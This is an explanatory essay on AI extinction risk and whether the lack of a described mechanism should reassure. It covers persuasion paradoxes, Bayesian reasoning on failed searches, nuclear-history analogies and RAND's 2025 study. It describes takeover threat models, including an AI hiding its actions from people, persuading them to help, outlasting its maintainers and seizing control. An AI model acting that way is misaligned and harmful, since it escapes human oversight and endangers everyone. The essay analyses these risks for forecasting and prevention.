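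A vivid story can convince people more than it should, whether it describes an AI takeover or a future in which AI cures every disease and nobody misuses it. But, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out about their own takeover story, an ending can be likely even if the particular path to it is improbable.

Asking for details is still worthwhile. Someone who doubts that any route exists can learn a lot from one that experts have examined and can't fault. A locksmith who opens a safe in front of its owner proves that it can be opened, even if a burglar would probably do it differently. Details also give people something to check before the predicted outcome. A forecast that AI will somehow kill everyone at some point contains nothing that anyone could test next year.

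Forecasters can partly avoid the dilemma by describing conditions instead of plots. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider several routes to catastrophe, including AI with the wrong goals, harmful use by people, failures inside organizations, and competition that pushes companies to deploy systems too early. They argue that severity depends on factors such as how capable and independent a system is, what it can reach outside its own computers, how long it can keep going, and whether society could recover. Researchers can look for ways to measure some of these now. The paper deliberately gives no procedures for causing harm, so it won't satisfy a critic who wants to see a complete route.

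### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen thinks three obstacles, which he calls persuasion paradoxes, would prevent anyone from making a conclusive case about extinction even if the danger were real.

One obstacle is that a convincing description of how to kill everyone would itself be dangerous. The best proof would be instructions that experts could check, and publishing them would make extinction more likely. Even a hint can help someone work out a method. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that he knew a simple way to make a nuclear bomb but didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, it inspired at least two people to work out plausible designs. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) explains that he cut a section about specific viruses from the published text of a talk, although all the facts in it were public. He expected critics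 to call the talk vague without the section and irresponsible with it, and thought it better to be vague.

This is a sensible policy, but people who have no mechanism in mind can also claim to be keeping one secret. Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software get around this problem by showing it to the company privately. The company can then confirm that the flaw is real without telling the public how to use it. Governments could ask trusted experts to examine dangerous AI scenarios in the same way, though everyone else would have to take the experts' word.

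Another obstacle is that a convincing argument that a technology will cause a catastrophe tends to prevent the catastrophe. If somebody had proved around 1940 that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Nielsen also gives the example of climate change, where better evidence has helped renewable energy grow by about 15% a year while fossil fuels have grown by no more than a few percent. But fossil fuels were still growing, so even a strong argument can take decades to change what people do. How much this obstacle matters for AI depends on how quickly governments and companies would act on a proof.

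The main obstacle to describing how a superintelligence could cause extinction is that any plan a person can write down in detail is one a person could have thought of. People can therefore describe dangers from other people, or from AI about as clever as people, but their lists will always omit the plans that only a superintelligence could think of. The magazine editor who rejected Vinge's story about a superhuman character had noticed the same problem.

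A plan that people can think of may still need superhuman abilities to carry out, such as breaking into ten thousand computer networks in the same hour. So a writer can outline some of the dangers of a superintelligence, mainly those from doing familiar things faster, more cheaply or in more places at once.

Nielsen thinks these obstacles would exist even if worries about superintelligence were "total baloney". They explain why nobody has described a convincing mechanism, but they are not evidence that one exists. They also make it harder to argue against the danger. If astronomers had no detailed account of how a meteor could wipe out humanity, that would be a fairly good reason not to worry about meteors, because astronomers have no motive to keep such an account quiet and don't need superhuman intelligence to work it out. Nielsen thinks the lack of such an account for superintelligence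 "isn't especially compelling" as a reason for reassurance.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that some people want direct proof before they worry, while others, including himself, are persuaded by simplified models. He compares this to the early debate on climate change, when the leading scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Scientists began to develop satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s, and they could test them against the real climate, whereas no superintelligent AI yet exists to test models on.

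### What a failed search shows

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a lethal mechanism exists, meaning some way for a superintelligence to kill everyone even if people resisted. A group of experts then looks for one and finds nothing. How much this should reassure her depends on the chance $d$ that the experts would have found a mechanism if there was one. Assuming they never report a mechanism that doesn't exist, Bayes' rule gives

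$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 planets like ours, 200 of which have a lethal mechanism, and experts on each planet search for one. If the search finds an existing mechanism 90% of the time, it finds 180 and misses 20. The experts then find nothing on 820 planets, and 20 of those, or about 2%, have a mechanism. If the search works only 10% of the time, it finds 20 and misses 180. The experts then find nothing on 980 planets, and 180 of those, or about 18%, have a mechanism.

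| Chance that the search would find an existing mechanism | Probability that one exists after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

A quick look around a kitchen is excellent evidence that it doesn't contain an elephant, but poor evidence that it doesn't contain a mouse. Anyone who feels safe because nobody has described a mechanism is assuming that people would have noticed one if it existed. Without that assumption, they are committing the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to treat uncertainty as a reason to feel safe.

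A failed search also never raises the probability. Experts are certain to find nothing if there is nothing to find, and the existence of a method can't make that outcome any more likely. Some people think our failure to foresee a method is a bad sign, because a superintelligence would use one nobody could foresee. But if so, experts would find nothing whether or not a method existed, so the forecaster should stay at 20% unless she has some other reason to go higher.

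Secrecy makes the public's evidence weaker than the experts' own. Suppose the experts would find an existing mechanism 90% of the time but announce it only one time in three, for fear that somebody would use it. The public would then hear about it only 30% of the time, so silence should lower the forecaster's probability that a mechanism exists to about 15% instead of 2%.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure only if the searches are different enough. If ten independent searches each had a 10% chance of success and all failed, the forecaster should lower her estimate from 20% to 8%. If the ten groups had read the same books and overlooked the same things, she should lower it only to about 18%, as she would after one failed search.

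The calculation also shows why it is a mistake to dismiss both kinds of story. If a critic would call any detailed mechanism far-fetched, however good it was, then no search could succeed by her standards, and she can't treat a failed search as evidence of safety. A critic who wants to use the lack of a mechanism as evidence should be able to say what sort of description would have changed her mind.

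None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe. Even if a lethal mechanism exists, a catastrophe would still require somebody to build a superintelligence, and the superintelligence to find the mechanism and do something that sets it off. The 20% is only a starting point for the arithmetic, and others could reasonably start much higher or lower.

### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a reason to think that even expert searches can miss a great deal. Scientists often support a theory by listing the possible explanations and ruling out the others, which works only if the right explanation is on the list. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that later scientists accepted, even though these fitted the evidence they had about as well as the theory they chose. He concluded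 that today's scientists are probably missing some too, and called this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

One of his main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that every part of the body sends out tiny particles, which collect in the eggs or sperm and build the same parts in the child. He didn't seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. That idea fitted his observations about as well as his own theory did, and it is much closer to modern genetics.

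Listing ten ways a superintelligence might kill people and ruling out each one is also an argument by elimination. Stanford's examples suggest that the list may be incomplete, so the search deserves a lower $d$, but they don't show that the missing items are deadly. People also overlook remedies, as Malthus did, and Nielsen warns against confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". The failed-search calculation applies to safety methods too. The failure to find a way to control a superintelligence is evidence that none exists only to the extent that researchers would have found one by now if one existed.

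Some philosophers think Stanford relies too much on old science. They argue that there are many more scientists now, with better instruments and more ways to criticize each other, so they may overlook less than Darwin did. Stanford has replied that modern funding and peer review favor cautious projects, which may leave less room for strange ideas. Another limitation is that his argument concerns fundamental theories, while a way to kill people might need only a new combination of things scientists already understand. His examples are weaker evidence of how often experts overlook such combinations.

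### Atomic energy and the burning atmosphere

In nuclear physics, experts have both overlooked a mechanism and correctly ruled one out. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

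Rutherford was right about the method he knew, firing charged particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which have no charge and can enter a nucleus more easily. If each atom split by a neutron released more than one new neutron, the reaction could sustain itself and grow. Rutherford already knew about the neutron, the most important ingredient, because one of his colleagues had discovered it the year before.

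Even Szilard had only part of the mechanism. He didn't know which element would work, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. In 1933 a critic could fairly have called his idea vague, yet the first bomb exploded less than twelve years later.

Admiral William Leahy made a different kind of mistake. According to Nielsen, he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, adding "I speak as an expert in explosives". By then the physicists working on the bomb could explain in detail why it should work. Leahy's doubts were poor evidence because he was judging a nuclear weapon by his experience of chemical ones. So when experts say they see no way for AI to cause a catastrophe, a forecaster should ask what their expertise is in.

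The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, understood that type of weapon far better than anyone else. Yet Nielsen reports that they expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got one of 15, because a material they thought would be inert took part in the reaction. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers knew the bomb was dangerous and knew the mechanism, but one wrong assumption made their estimate of the explosion too small by a factor of two and a half.

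In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report on the wartime fear that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A fire goes out if it loses energy faster than it produces it, so they compared the two rates for burning air. Where they were unsure of a number, they generally chose one that made ignition more likely. They calculated that the air would still lose energy faster than it produced it, and concluded that the fire wouldn't spread.

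With this method, the physicists only had to show that a fire would run out of energy however it started, without having to imagine every possible cause. Such a search can have a $d$ close to 100%, because the theory covers all the cases at once.

It can still contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very low estimate of risk can't be more reliable than the argument behind it:

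$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% if this one does. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is flawed. Nielsen writes that he is glad the physicists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about the nitrogen.

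These stories are famous because they are dramatic, which makes them a poor guide to how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 proposed mechanisms in the last century and were wrong about ten. A book of great scientific blunders would describe only those ten. The book would look the same if experts had dismissed only 20 mechanisms and been wrong about half.

In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported a thicker form of water, later called polywater. In 1969 an American scientist warned in *Nature* that it might spread and convert all the water on Earth into polywater. Others soon found that it was ordinary water with impurities in it. The people who doubted the danger were right, but hardly anyone quotes them today. To estimate how often experts overlook a real mechanism, we would need to collect their dismissals before the outcomes were known, as forecasting tournaments do with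 predictions. Without such a list, the nuclear cases show only that excellent scientists can miss a mechanism that is close to being discovered.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, carried out a search of this kind for extinction threats from AI. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer, a physical scientist, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong.

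They considered how AI might exploit three dangers that people already worry about: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They counted only disasters that killed everyone, so one that killed billions but left a few thousand survivors able to rebuild the population didn't qualify. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

The team concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world. There are too few weapons to reach everybody directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland. Like the calculation about the atmosphere, this part of the study puts a limit on the damage regardless of how the AI would get control of the weapons.

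The RAND team was less sure about disease. Even an illness that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard about it. An AI would have to find these survivors and kill them another way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could neither show that disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

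Deliberate climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave some places habitable, but the team found that industry could in principle make enough of certain much stronger greenhouse gases to leave none. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But the researchers couldn't say what AI would contribute, since people could do the same without it.

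Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to succeed in any of these ways:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions from them
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone

The conjunction rule applies more strongly to this list than to the plot of a story, because the team considered all four items necessary. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, an AI would have all four about 6% of the time. But an AI that could run factories without people would probably also be good at persuasion. If the goal had a 50% chance and each ability had an 80% chance given the items before it, the chance of all four would be about 26%. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending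 to.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to reduce such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three dangers that people already know about. It also thought the study left out the most important step, an AI taking control. An AI that controlled the world could cause extinction later, by any method and as slowly as it liked. Conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

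The comparison with Rotterdam leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands and could occupy it after the surrender. An AI would need an equivalent, such as robots or human allies. But the general objection is sound. MIRI's example of an AI whose industry grows until its waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable isn't among RAND's three scenarios, and it doesn't require the AI to aim for extinction.

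One reader of the Observatory's reply wrote that it "could have done with a concrete example". Another accepted that people can't reason like a superhuman mind, but thought that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that the first step should be to name a method RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that killing a population is easy once somebody controls it, as many genocides have shown. This argues that the details wouldn't matter, but it assumes the AI has already gained control, which is the step the reader would most want explained.

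How much RAND's study should change a forecaster's mind depends on where she thought the danger lay. Suppose that, of her original 20%, she put 5% on mechanisms within RAND's three areas and 15% on mechanisms outside them. If RAND had searched its areas with 90% reliability and found nothing, she should have lowered her estimate only to about 16%, because the search couldn't have found anything elsewhere. RAND's actual findings were less reassuring, because it ruled out only one of the three areas with much confidence. The study should considerably reassure someone who had put nearly all the danger in nuclear war, but someone who worried mainly about inventions that only a superintelligence could make has learned very little from it.

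The study shows that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, which matters to anyone who conflates the two. It is much less reassuring about catastrophe in the broader sense, which includes a nuclear war that kills billions and a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people greatly value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases that trap the most heat, watching more carefully for new diseases, and researching AI safety. Most of these measures protect against mechanisms that someone has already described.

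Precautions against an unknown mechanism have to come earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people who worry about a sudden loss of control spend relatively little effort on concrete scenarios, because they mostly want to prevent superintelligence or give it safe goals. For example, developers could stop when their models come close to a dangerous level of automated research. A government can justify such a rule without knowing what a superintelligence would do, much as a fire inspector can forbid a shop to store petrol without knowing where the spark would come from. But the inspector knows from long experience that petrol burns, while the government would have to rely on disputed arguments about what a superintelligence would want and how much it could do.
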